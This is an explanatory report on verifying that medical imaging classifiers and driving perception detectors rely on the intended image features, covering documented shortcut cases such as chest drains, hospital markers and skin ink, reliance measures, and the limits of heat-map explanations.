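# Checking that medical imaging and driving perception models rely on the right features

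## What has to be shown, and why is a good test score not enough?

Computer vision models learn to interpret images from examples that people have labelled. Radiology commonly uses classifiers, which take a scan, such as a chest X-ray, and return a score for how likely a disease is. Vehicles use detectors, which take camera frames and return boxes around the people, cars and cyclists in view, each with a label and a confidence score. A radiologist can overrule a classifier's score, but an emergency braking system may act on a detector's boxes before any human has reacted.

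Medical imaging and driving perception models are usually deep neural networks. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes the parts of a scan classifier. The backbone, a long series of layers, transforms the pixels into a list of internal numbers. The prediction layer then multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs a probability of disease. Training adjusts the network's weights until the outputs match the labels. A person can't read any meaning directly from the internal numbers, and nobody specifies which properties of the image the network should use.

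So the network may learn any feature that helps it reproduce the labels, including shortcuts. A feature is any nameable property of the image, and a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease or object itself. One example is a metal token that one hospital places on its X-rays. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia model that exploited such cues.

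Approving a system like this requires both validation of performance, which measures how often the outputs are right in the intended use, and verification of reliance, which checks that the outputs depend on the features they should. Most written requirements cover only performance. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, has six performance requirements for the component that recognises pedestrians. These include reaching 93% accuracy within 80 metres, missing no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and placing each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position. A detector could meet all six without anyone knowing whether it responds to people or to the pavement they tend to stand on.

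### An invented example

Suppose that a hospital wants software to find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. (The case and all its numbers are made up.) Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube between the ribs to let the trapped air out. This tube, a chest drain, shows up plainly on later X-rays. The hospital tests the software on 1,000 images:

| | Drain visible | No drain | Total |
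|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| No collapsed lung | 10 | 490 | 500 |

A model that responds only to drains would label an image "collapsed" if it shows a drain and "not collapsed" if it doesn't. It would be right on 400 + 490 = 890 images, or 89%. It would catch 80% of the collapsed lungs and wrongly flag only 2% of the other patients. But it would be useless to the hospital, which wanted the software to find collapsed lungs that nobody has treated yet. Those are the 100 without a drain, and the model would miss all of them.

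Testing only on images without drains doesn't necessarily reveal the problem either. The model answers "not collapsed" on all 590 of these images and is still right on 490 of them, or 83%. The problem shows up only in the detection rate among untreated patients, which is zero, and a tester has to think of drains before computing that number.

A second model might respond to the lung itself and get 55 images wrong in each row of the table. It would have the same 89% accuracy as the first model. If its errors were spread evenly, it would find 89 of the 100 untreated patients.

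Geirhos and colleagues explain why this happens in general. Developers usually split one collection of images at random into a training part and a test part, so whatever predicts the label in one part predicts it in the other. In their toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons using training images where the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network can solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. Testing it on similar images can't show which rule it uses. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes to new positions, a standard network dropped to random guessing because it had learned to judge by position.

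External validation tests a model on data from places, devices or conditions absent from development. How much it helps depends on where the shortcut came from. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling created. If a photographer's signature happens to appear on all the pictures of waterbirds, that correlation comes from sampling, and pictures from another source will probably expose it. But waterbirds really do spend more time near water, so that correlation will appear in the new pictures too. Similarly, doctors everywhere put chest drains into patients with collapsed lungs, so the model that relies on drains could score well at other hospitals.

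### What it means to rely on a feature

A model relies on a feature if changing that feature alone would change its output. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, give this idea a formula:

reliance of f on C = E[ f(image) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(image) | do(C = 0) ]

Here f is the trained model, C is a feature that is either present (1) or absent (0), and E is the average over images. The "do" marks an intervention, in which someone sets the feature to 1 or 0 and leaves everything else alone, instead of collecting images that happen to have it. Ideally, one would make a copy of each X-ray in which only the drain differs, subtract the model's output without the drain from its output with the drain, and average the differences.

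The invented drain model outputs 1 or 0, and its reliance on the drain is 1. Its reliance on the collapsed lung is 0, because restoring or collapsing the lung while leaving the drain in place does not change the output. Yet across the 1,000 test images, the correlation between collapsed lungs and the model's output is about 0.79. Someone who looked only at the correlation would conclude that the model had learned the disease.

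The formula has weaknesses. Increases on some images can cancel decreases on others, so the average can be zero even when individual images are affected. The formula also assumes that a feature can change by itself, which fails when two features exclude each other. The answer also depends on how the change is made, because pasting a car into a photograph is a different intervention from photographing a street with one more car in it. Goyal and colleagues call estimation in a real-world setting "exceedingly challenging", since nobody has a full account of how the contents of natural images are related.

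People often confuse three claims about a model: that it encodes a feature, meaning the feature can be recovered from its internal numbers; that the feature correlates with its output; and that its output depends on the feature. Only the third claim means that the model relies on the feature.

A small experiment by Goyal and colleagues shows that a model may not depend on a feature even when that feature correlates with the right answer. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and coloured 90% of the horizontal bars red but only 10% of the vertical ones. With enough training data, the network did not rely on colour at all, and swapping red for green left its predictions unchanged. Yet TCAV, an established method for scoring how much a named concept matters to a model, gave colour an importance of 1.0. Mistakes like this can lead people to fault a sound model or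 clear a bad one.

It is even easier to mistake encoding information for using it. Glocker and colleagues point out that two tasks can draw on the same internal numbers and weight them differently. A network that detects disease may therefore hold enough information to reveal a patient's race even though its prediction layer doesn't use that information. Finding out whether it does requires examining what the prediction layer does with the numbers.

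Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tried to measure the gap. They used 230,697 chest X-rays from one hospital and six pretrained image models, adding a simple prediction layer to each model and leaving the rest unchanged. For each of 24 patient characteristics, they first measured how well the model's internal numbers predicted it. Then they removed the part of those numbers that varied linearly with the characteristic, retrained the prediction layer and recorded how much worse it became at recognising ten chest findings. They measured both using AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).

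A patient's sex could be predicted from the model's internal numbers with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing the information about sex lowered the score on the chest findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUROC of 0.774, yet removing the information about it lowered the score by 0.018, the largest drop. How well a model encodes something is evidently a poor guide to how much its predictions worsen without it.

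The near-zero drop for sex is weaker evidence than it looks. Kim and colleagues call their measure associational, not causal. A more flexible network could still recover sex from the numbers left after the subtraction, with an AUROC of 0.97. Retraining can also let the prediction layer find a substitute for whatever it lost. A small drop therefore shows that a simple prediction layer could manage without the linear signal, but it doesn't show that a particular deployed model doesn't rely on sex.

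### Faithful and plausible explanations

Networks don't come with readable reasons for their outputs, so developers add explanations, such as a sentence of text or a heat map that colours the regions contributing most to an output. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the output depended on, and plausible if it looks right to an expert. These qualities are independent. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which made this distinction for language software, warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

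For the drain model, a heat map that highlights the drain is faithful but implausible, and it is useful because any radiologist would object. If it highlighted the edge of the lung instead, it would be plausible but unfaithful, and the radiologist would approve a useless model. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a similar case, in which a classifier separates sick from healthy patients by using patient information in the image background. An explanation that highlights this background agrees poorly with a radiologist's tumour outlines but may still describe the flawed classifier correctly.

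Lago and colleagues recommend scoring plausibility and fidelity (their word for faithfulness) independently, which seems right. But they assess plausibility first and use early failures to decide which explanations to drop. That may be sensible when choosing what to show doctors, but in a search for shortcuts it risks discarding the explanations that would reveal one.

Faithfulness is hard to measure because there is no known correct explanation to compare against. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) advises researchers not to claim faithfulness until someone settles what the ground truth is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, which researchers approach through proxies that can disagree.

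Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, define an explanation as a hypothesis in words about what a model does, and a useful one must predict the model's output on new images. They tested this idea on a published model that scores bowel-cancer tissue for risk. Their explanation, based on earlier analyses, was that poorly organised tumour and invasion into fat raise the score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it. This would seem reasonable to a pathologist. They then slid a small window across the slides and watched how the score changed as each kind of tissue came into view. Healthy glands often raised the score, contrary to the prediction, and immune cells sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it. Only the prediction about fat held up consistently. Sliding the window also changes what else lies at its edge, so this test is rougher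 than the formula calls for, but it was enough to show that a reasonable-sounding explanation did not reliably predict the model's output.

### Writing down what counts as a right feature

Someone has to specify which features are the right ones before any of these checks can begin, and the image data can't supply the answer. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* formally defines a correlation as spurious when it links the answer to a feature that isn't relevant to the given task. The water behind a bird is spurious if the task is to classify birds by anatomy, but it becomes relevant, and anatomy spurious, if the task is to classify them by habitat. Similarly, the chest drain would be good evidence if the task were to compile a register of everyone treated for a collapsed lung.

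A definition of "clinically meaningful" therefore has to specify a task. For rating breast density, Lago and colleagues say, an explanation should focus on the dense tissue. For finding a tumour, they distinguish the lesion from surrounding anatomy that radiologists also consult, so a definition has to specify whether the surroundings count. For the invented hospital, the definition might require the output to depend on the visible edge of the lung and the missing lung markings beyond it, and to change by no more than a stated amount when someone adds or removes a drain. That amount has to be stated because Lago and colleagues leave thresholds for explanations to each application, and reliance will likewise have no threshold unless someone sets one.

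The problem is harder in driving because context is often real evidence. A car is far more likely to be on a road than in the sky (Jamali et al., 2025, *Context in object detection*), so a detector that gives some weight to the road isn't making a mistake. But context can also cause misses. *ContextShift* (2026) altered the surroundings of objects in ordinary photographs and graded how well each object and background usually go together. It reports that the detectors formed fewer candidate boxes, and that the resulting misses were mostly not low-confidence detections. This suggests that lowering the confidence threshold wouldn't recover many of the missed objects. A definition of the right features for a pedestrian detector might allow context to raise confidence but forbid it to make the detector miss a visible person.

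A perception model can rely too heavily even on a feature that is physically part of the object. A parked car can hide a pedestrian's legs, for example, so a detector that depends on seeing legs may miss that person. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared how often pedestrian detectors missed people with different joints hidden. At one of its thresholds, the miss rate was on average 21.1 percentage points higher with lower-body joints hidden, against 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. People behind parked cars also differ from people in the open in other ways, so these figures suggest reliance on legs but don't measure it. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) propose a "concept specification" that would make such questions explicit. It lists what the system must perceive, such as a pedestrian's pose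 and extent, along with conditions that may affect perception, including occlusion, lighting and clothing. It is separate from the performance specification, which sets detection ranges and error bounds.

A written definition can also be too narrow, because experts don't know every informative feature. *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* describes a network that predicted survival from stained tissue slides. When the researchers grouped the image patches by similarity, the group with the highest average risk score (2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next group) showed tumour cells close to fat. The amount of this pattern in a patient's tissue independently predicted survival. Five people then tried to recognise the pattern in 200 patches, with accuracies between 87% and 95.5%.

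Pathologists had meanwhile described a similar marker by eye, in which tumour cells directly touch fat cells at the tumour's advancing edge. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) compared the two markers, using a team with members from both lines of work. All 25 of the most typical machine-found patches met the pathologists' definition, as did 66.9% of the 175 the team reviewed from the original study, but none of 125 patches without the machine-found pattern did. Among cancers that lacked direct contact, the machine-found pattern was not significantly linked to worse outcomes, so part of what the network had picked up may have no prognostic value. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a meta-analysis of the pathologists' marker, included only retrospective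 studies.

Before any of this work, a reviewer using a list of approved features would have had to call the fat pattern a shortcut. A better definition includes a third category, for features that are unfamiliar and not yet judged, and specifies what evidence would move a feature out of it.

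## What wrong cues have models been caught using, and how were they found?

The drain-reading model in the invented example has a real counterpart. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a public copy of a well-known chest X-ray classifier, built from a collection of 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUROC for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) was 0.87, close to the published result. A radiologist then reviewed the model's false alarms and misses and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain.

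Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The model's AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one, who still needed treatment. The overall AUROC looked good because 80% of the cases had drains.

That gap doesn't prove that the model relied on drains, because the two groups may differ in other ways. The same study found that a hip-fracture model caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, a gap that could arise without a shortcut. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the NIH labels come from written reports and that some images taken after treatment still carry a positive label. Training on such images makes a network even more likely to rely on the drain.

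Stronger evidence comes from changing how often drains appear. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) studied pneumothorax models that performed differently on men and women, in datasets where drains were more common in one sex than the other. The performance gap was statistically significant with the natural mix of drains (p < 0.001), but not after the researchers balanced the data by drain (p > 0.1). A gap could still exist without being significant, but the result supports their conclusion that the drain shortcut caused a large part of the difference. Someone who saw only the scores for men and women could have attributed the gap to anatomy.

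Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried using software to find such groups without a radiologist, by clustering the test images according to the network's internal numbers. Among the collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 84% of the cluster with few errors and 17% of the cluster with many, so a person comparing the two would probably have noticed them. The same method failed on a collection of bone X-rays, where metal hardware appeared in 26% of one cluster and 29% of the other. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that checks on recorded attributes, such as age and sex, can't detect problems in the image signal that aren't in the patient's records.

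### The hospital as a clue

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained classifiers on X-rays from NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept 3,807 images from Indiana University's hospital network for outside testing. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so identifying the hospital would by itself help a model predict the label.

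The classifier trained on images from both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana images. The 0.931 looks suspicious even without the Indiana result, because the same classifier scored lower on each hospital's images alone, with 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. Based on the hospitals' pneumonia rates, in nearly three-quarters of these pairs the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. A model that recognises the hospital gets all of those pairs right. Zech and colleagues confirmed this by ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, ignoring the image, and this rule achieved an AUROC of 0.861.

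They then tested the suspicion directly, by building training sets that differed only in how the disease was divided between the hospitals. Each had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Three of the five sets show the pattern:

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUROC at the two training hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
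| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model scored on images from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it scored on images from elsewhere. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so those figures are imprecise (the last has a 95% interval of 0.552 to 0.730), but the direction is clear. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, likewise found that models' reliance on shortcuts depended on how strongly the shortcut correlated with the label in training.

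A separate network identified NIH and Mount Sinai images with over 99.9% accuracy, and heat maps showed that the metal token in the corner was especially influential. Removing the token wouldn't have solved the problem, because other parts of the image could also be used to identify the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty.

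Training at a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with their colours inverted. The researchers discovered this only afterwards, by looking at the images.

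### COVID-19 models and the markers on the film

Early in the pandemic, many teams trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt detectors of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and negative images from the NIH collection. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* the next year (Allen School, 2021).

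The detectors did well on new images from those sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations. Simpler models, which might be less prone to learning shortcuts, had the same problem. The original detectors still had it when the researchers counted as positive only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Performance also dropped by a large amount when they trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first collection, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

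The drop showed that something was wrong but not which cue was responsible, so DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps to look for it. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the shoulders, the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. An image generator trained to make negative X-rays look positive, and positive ones look negative, also kept adding and removing these letters.

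The researchers then edited the images. In one pair, they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's score for COVID-19 rose by 13.85 in log odds, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and the positive image's score fell by 5.63. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's score more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's score more. Moving the shoulders in another image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised its score by 6.57.

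These tests change one thing and measure how the output changes, so they come close to the definition of reliance. But they cover selected images and don't give an average over the whole collection. The study's broader claim, that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease, is an inference from two findings. Half the performance disappeared on outside data, and there was evidence that some shortcuts, such as patient positioning, worked in both collections and could have contributed to the half that remained.

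Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before examining any particular model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each try to separate positive from negative images by a single property, such as sharpness. If a network succeeds, a model could use that property as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast each predicted the label in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method cannot rule out shortcuts based on properties it does not test.

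### Ink on the skin

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) found that a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe was also using a shortcut, the ink marks on patients' skin. Doctors often mark the skin with violet ink before removing a suspicious mole, so ink may well have been more common around the melanomas in the training images.

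The study used three sets of 130 images: moles without ink, moles with ink, and the inked images cropped to remove the ink. Of 107 benign moles, the classifier wrongly flagged 17 without ink and 58 with it, so specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. After cropping, it flagged only 3. It caught 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it, so counting only missed cancers would have made the ink seem helpful. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019) reported the practical lesson to dermatologists.

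### When nobody can see the cue

Doctors can see ink, drains and markers once someone points them out, but models can also detect information that human experts can't. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which human experts can't do. The networks reached AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, including X-rays from outside sources. The researchers tested several possible explanations, but none came close to accounting for the result. Body mass index, for instance, predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55.

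Medical images contain information that models can use to identify a patient's race. Unlike in the other cases, nobody caught a disease model relying on this information. But the finding rules out some ways of checking, because a radiologist can't recognise race in a highlighted region and an engineer can't erase a cue that nobody has located.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, propose a way to check whether a model uses a sensitive attribute as a shortcut. They train one network to predict the attribute and another to predict the disease from balanced data, then compare which image regions matter to each network and to the model being tested. If the tested model ranks regions much as the attribute predictor does, it may be using the same information. They describe this evidence as correlational.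 The method also needs heat maps that accurately show which regions each model relies on, and the attribute must be recorded.

### A brake light and a crash

A driving model can learn to use a cue that is a result of the right action instead of a reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive by copying recordings of a human driver. The camera also sees a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so "brake when the light is on" predicts the driver's actions very well in the recordings. The rule is useless on the road because the light stays off until somebody brakes. A network trained with the dashboard covered has less information but drives better, because it has to learn to respond to pedestrians ahead.

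The brake light is an illustration, and the measured results come from simulated control tasks and Atari games. De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the network's input, which in the games meant drawing it on the screen as a number. Networks given the previous action performed worse than those without it. To find out which inputs a network should use, they either asked the expert what to do in selected situations or let the network act and measured how well it did.

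Replaying recorded drives can miss this mistake in an end-to-end driving model, a single network that turns sensor input into driving decisions. In a recording, the human has already braked, and the images show the effects. Recordings from other cities would have the same flaw, so testing on them wouldn't necessarily help. The mistake has consequences only when the model controls a vehicle, whether real or simulated.

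Some perception failures don't involve a wrong cue. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in automated mode killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The vehicle's records show that it detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It then switched several times between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never labelled her a pedestrian.

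The system predicted where an object would go partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded that history each time the label changed. As a result, although the woman was walking steadily towards the vehicle's path, the software treated her either as standing still or as traffic moving along the next lane. It did not conclude that she was in the vehicle's way until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, a delay that Uber had built in to guard against false alarms.

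The NTSB also found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It named the operator's failure to watch the road, because she was looking at her phone, as the probable cause.

Checking the classifier's features would have missed the discarded history. "Bicycle" is a reasonable label for someone pushing a bicycle, and the classifier could have reached it from the right features, the wheels and frame. A more useful test would have been to replay the track of a person crossing the road, change only the label from moment to moment, and check whether the predicted path stayed the same. This is still an intervention in the sense of the reliance formula, but it changes a signal passed between two parts of the software instead of the image.

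### Do current models still do this?

The networks in most of these medical cases date from 2020 or earlier, and each learned from a few collections of labelled images. Developers have since moved towards foundation models, which learn from very large collections and serve many tasks. Broader training might reduce the influence of any one hospital's quirks.

Recent evidence suggests that models still use shortcuts, though perhaps of a different kind. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, edited one disease at a time into normal chest X-rays and found that two foundation models, ElixrB and Ark+, also gave higher scores for diseases that the edit was not meant to add. A model's pneumonia score, for example, may partly reflect signs of other illnesses. This kind of wrong cue is harder to notice than a metal token because it is real pathology.

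A good average score can also hide failures in vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* covers both general-purpose and medically adapted models, including MedGemma and MedVLM-R1, and reports that performance collapses on particular findings. To guard against faulty labels, the researchers repeated their main result on X-rays in which a radiologist had outlined every collapsed lung. They also gave every demographic group the same mix of findings and labels, so that differences in the cases wouldn't be mistaken for differences in how the model treats each group. Like the drain labels for the older classifier, their result shows where the models fail, but it doesn't identify what the models were relying on instead.

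### How the cases came to light

Seven of these studies showed, or nearly showed, that a trained model relied on a wrong cue. The count excludes the work on race and on COVIDx, which showed that a cue was available but not that a particular disease model used it. It also excludes the Tempe crash and the vision-language study, where nobody identified a wrong visual cue.

| Study | Cue | What exposed the problem | Part played by heat maps |
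|---|---|---|---|
| Zech and colleagues | Hospital | Outside data | Located the token afterwards |
| DeGrave and colleagues | Side markers, positioning | Outside data | Suggested which cues to test |
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | Chest drain | Review of errors, then subgroup results | None |
| *Slicing Through Bias* | Chest drain | Subgroup results | None reported |
| Winkler and colleagues | Skin ink | Deliberate change | Pointed to the ink afterwards |
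| de Haan and colleagues | Previous action | Deliberate change | None |
| Cooke and colleagues | Other diseases | Deliberate change | None |

Of the seven cases, two were found by testing on outside data, two by comparing results across subgroups, and three by making deliberate changes to the input. None was found by reading an explanation, although the researchers in the COVID-19 study used heat maps to decide what to edit. Without the heat maps, DeGrave and colleagues would have known that their detectors failed on data from Spain, but they might not have thought to check the shoulders.

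Seven well-known studies aren't a random sample, and the tally doesn't measure how many shortcuts each method misses. It also excludes shortcuts that researchers have found by ranking the concepts inside a model. The three teams that made deliberate changes had an advantage because they already had a cue in mind when they designed their experiments. A hospital checking a new product may not have one. In that case, the method in the table that needs the fewest resources is probably the one that revealed the drains, which took a radiologist with enough time to look through many of the model's mistakes.

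## Can heat maps or a model's own written reasons show what it relied on?

Heat maps helped DeGrave and colleagues choose which parts of the COVID-19 X-rays to edit. Checking a model would take much less work if people could trust the map and skip the edits. Whether they can trust it depends on what the colours measure, and most methods measure something other than how much the model relied on each part of the image.

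### How software makes a heat map

The simplest kind is a gradient map, which *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* traces to Simonyan and colleagues. For every pixel, the software calculates

heat(pixel) = ∂(score) / ∂(pixel)

This is the slope of the model's score, meaning how fast the score would rise or fall if someone brightened that pixel very slightly and left the others alone. Training already requires similar slopes for the network's weights, so the software can get the slopes for all the pixels by working backwards through the network once. The software usually ignores whether each slope is positive or negative and colours the pixels with the steepest slopes brightest. As the survey points out, such a map doesn't distinguish pixels that support a diagnosis from pixels that count against it.

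A slope also describes only how the output responds to tiny changes. Suppose the invented drain model's output rises with the visible length of the drain and levels off at 1 once 5 centimetres are showing. On an X-ray with 20 centimetres of drain, changing any single pixel leaves the output at 1. Every slope is therefore zero and the map is blank, even though erasing the whole drain would take the output from 1 to 0.

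Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, works at a coarser level. It was designed for convolutional networks, whose layers slide small pattern detectors across the image. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly its pattern appears at each position. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the last of these layers often produces hundreds of feature maps or more, each with only 7 × 7 cells.

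The software calculates the slope of the score with respect to every cell of every feature map. It then averages the slopes within each map, which gives that map a single weight:

w_k = (1/Z) Σ_cells ∂(score) / ∂A_k(cell)

Here A_k is the k-th feature map and Z is the number of cells in it. Next, the software adds up the weighted maps cell by cell and replaces any negative total with zero:

heat(cell) = max(0, Σ_k w_k A_k(cell))

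Finally, it stretches the small grid over the original image. Suppose there are two feature maps with weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their values are 4 and 1 gets a heat of 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell where their values are 0 and 3 comes to −0.6, so it is set to zero and stays uncoloured, although it lowered the score.

Removing the negative totals hides evidence against the disease. Each cell in the coarse grid covers 32 × 32 pixels, and its values also depend on a much wider area around it, so colour over the edge of a lung could come from a drain next to it.

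### Maps for object detectors

Making a heat map for a detector takes more decisions because a detector returns many boxes instead of one score. An engineer has to pick one box and one of its numbers, such as the confidence that it contains a pedestrian, and then calculate the slopes of that number. A frame with 20 boxes could have 20 maps for the labels and another 80 for the edge positions.

An engineer without access to the detector's internals can cover random parts of the frame, run the detector again, and record how well the closest new box matches the original in position, label and confidence. After many repetitions, the heat map is hottest over the areas that were usually visible when the boxes matched well. This method needs many runs per box, and the covered frames look unlike anything a camera would record on a road.

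Both methods start from a box, but a missed pedestrian, the most dangerous mistake, may not have one. Detectors form more candidate boxes than they report, so the engineer can sometimes recover a discarded candidate and explain its score. But *ContextShift* reported that unusual surroundings reduced the number of candidates, and if the detector forms no candidate for a person, neither method has a score to explain.

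### Does the map depend on what the model learned?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A tester makes a heat map for a trained network, then replaces the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the output back towards the image, making a new map after each layer. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned about the task, so a map that still looks the same can't be showing what the network had learned.

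Some popular methods failed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes at each layer on the way back to the image, produced maps that hardly changed when the layers near the output had random weights. These maps often resemble a drawing of the image's edges, and they look convincing because an expert would also look at the edges of organs and objects.

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) used this test as one of four criteria for evaluating eight heat-map methods on chest X-rays. The other three were whether a map covered the abnormal area, whether two networks with the same design gave similar maps, and whether networks with different designs did. They used 10,675 images for collapsed lungs, where experts had outlined the abnormality, and 14,863 for pneumonia, where experts had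 drawn boxes around it.

To measure coverage, the researchers treated each pixel as a yes-or-no prediction and calculated the area under the precision–recall curve. This score is 1 if the map marks all of the abnormal area and nothing else. They also averaged all the training and validation outlines into one image and scored that same image for every patient.

| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
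| Worst heat-map method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline, ignoring the patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat-map method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, was the only method significantly better than the average outline. But it failed the randomisation test on both collections. A method failed this test if its maps from a fully scrambled network resembled the originals more than maps of two different patients usually resembled each other. Five of the eight methods failed on collapsed lungs, two failed on pneumonia, and none of the eight met all four criteria.

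Guided backpropagation passed here, although it had failed in 2018. One likely reason is that Arun and colleagues judged the maps after scrambling every layer, while the earlier failure concerned the layers near the output. Results for XRAI also vary between studies. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024) tested methods on musculoskeletal images against four trustworthiness criteria. XRAI passed the sensitivity test, but again no method met all four criteria. Developers should therefore cite a pass only if they obtained it with the same network and type of image that their product uses.

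Even then, passing the randomisation test is weak evidence that a map is faithful. If someone inverted every correct map, so that the important regions were dark and the rest bright, the inverted maps would still change when the weights did, so they would pass too. The test can therefore only identify maps that are uninformative.

The two similarity criteria are also hard to interpret, because two networks can reach the same accuracy by relying on different features, and faithful maps of them should then differ. On collapsed lungs, XRAI maps from two networks with the same design had an average similarity of 0.643, where 1 means identical. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that explanations need not agree across models, but treat agreement as desirable.

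### When a map misses the disease

Comparisons with radiologists' outlines are ambiguous in a similar way. On chest X-rays, common heat-map methods generally locate findings less well than a second group of radiologists does. The gap is largest for small findings and for complicated shapes that a heat map's coarse grid can't trace. A classifier can also recognise tubes and wires almost perfectly while its heat map locates them poorly.

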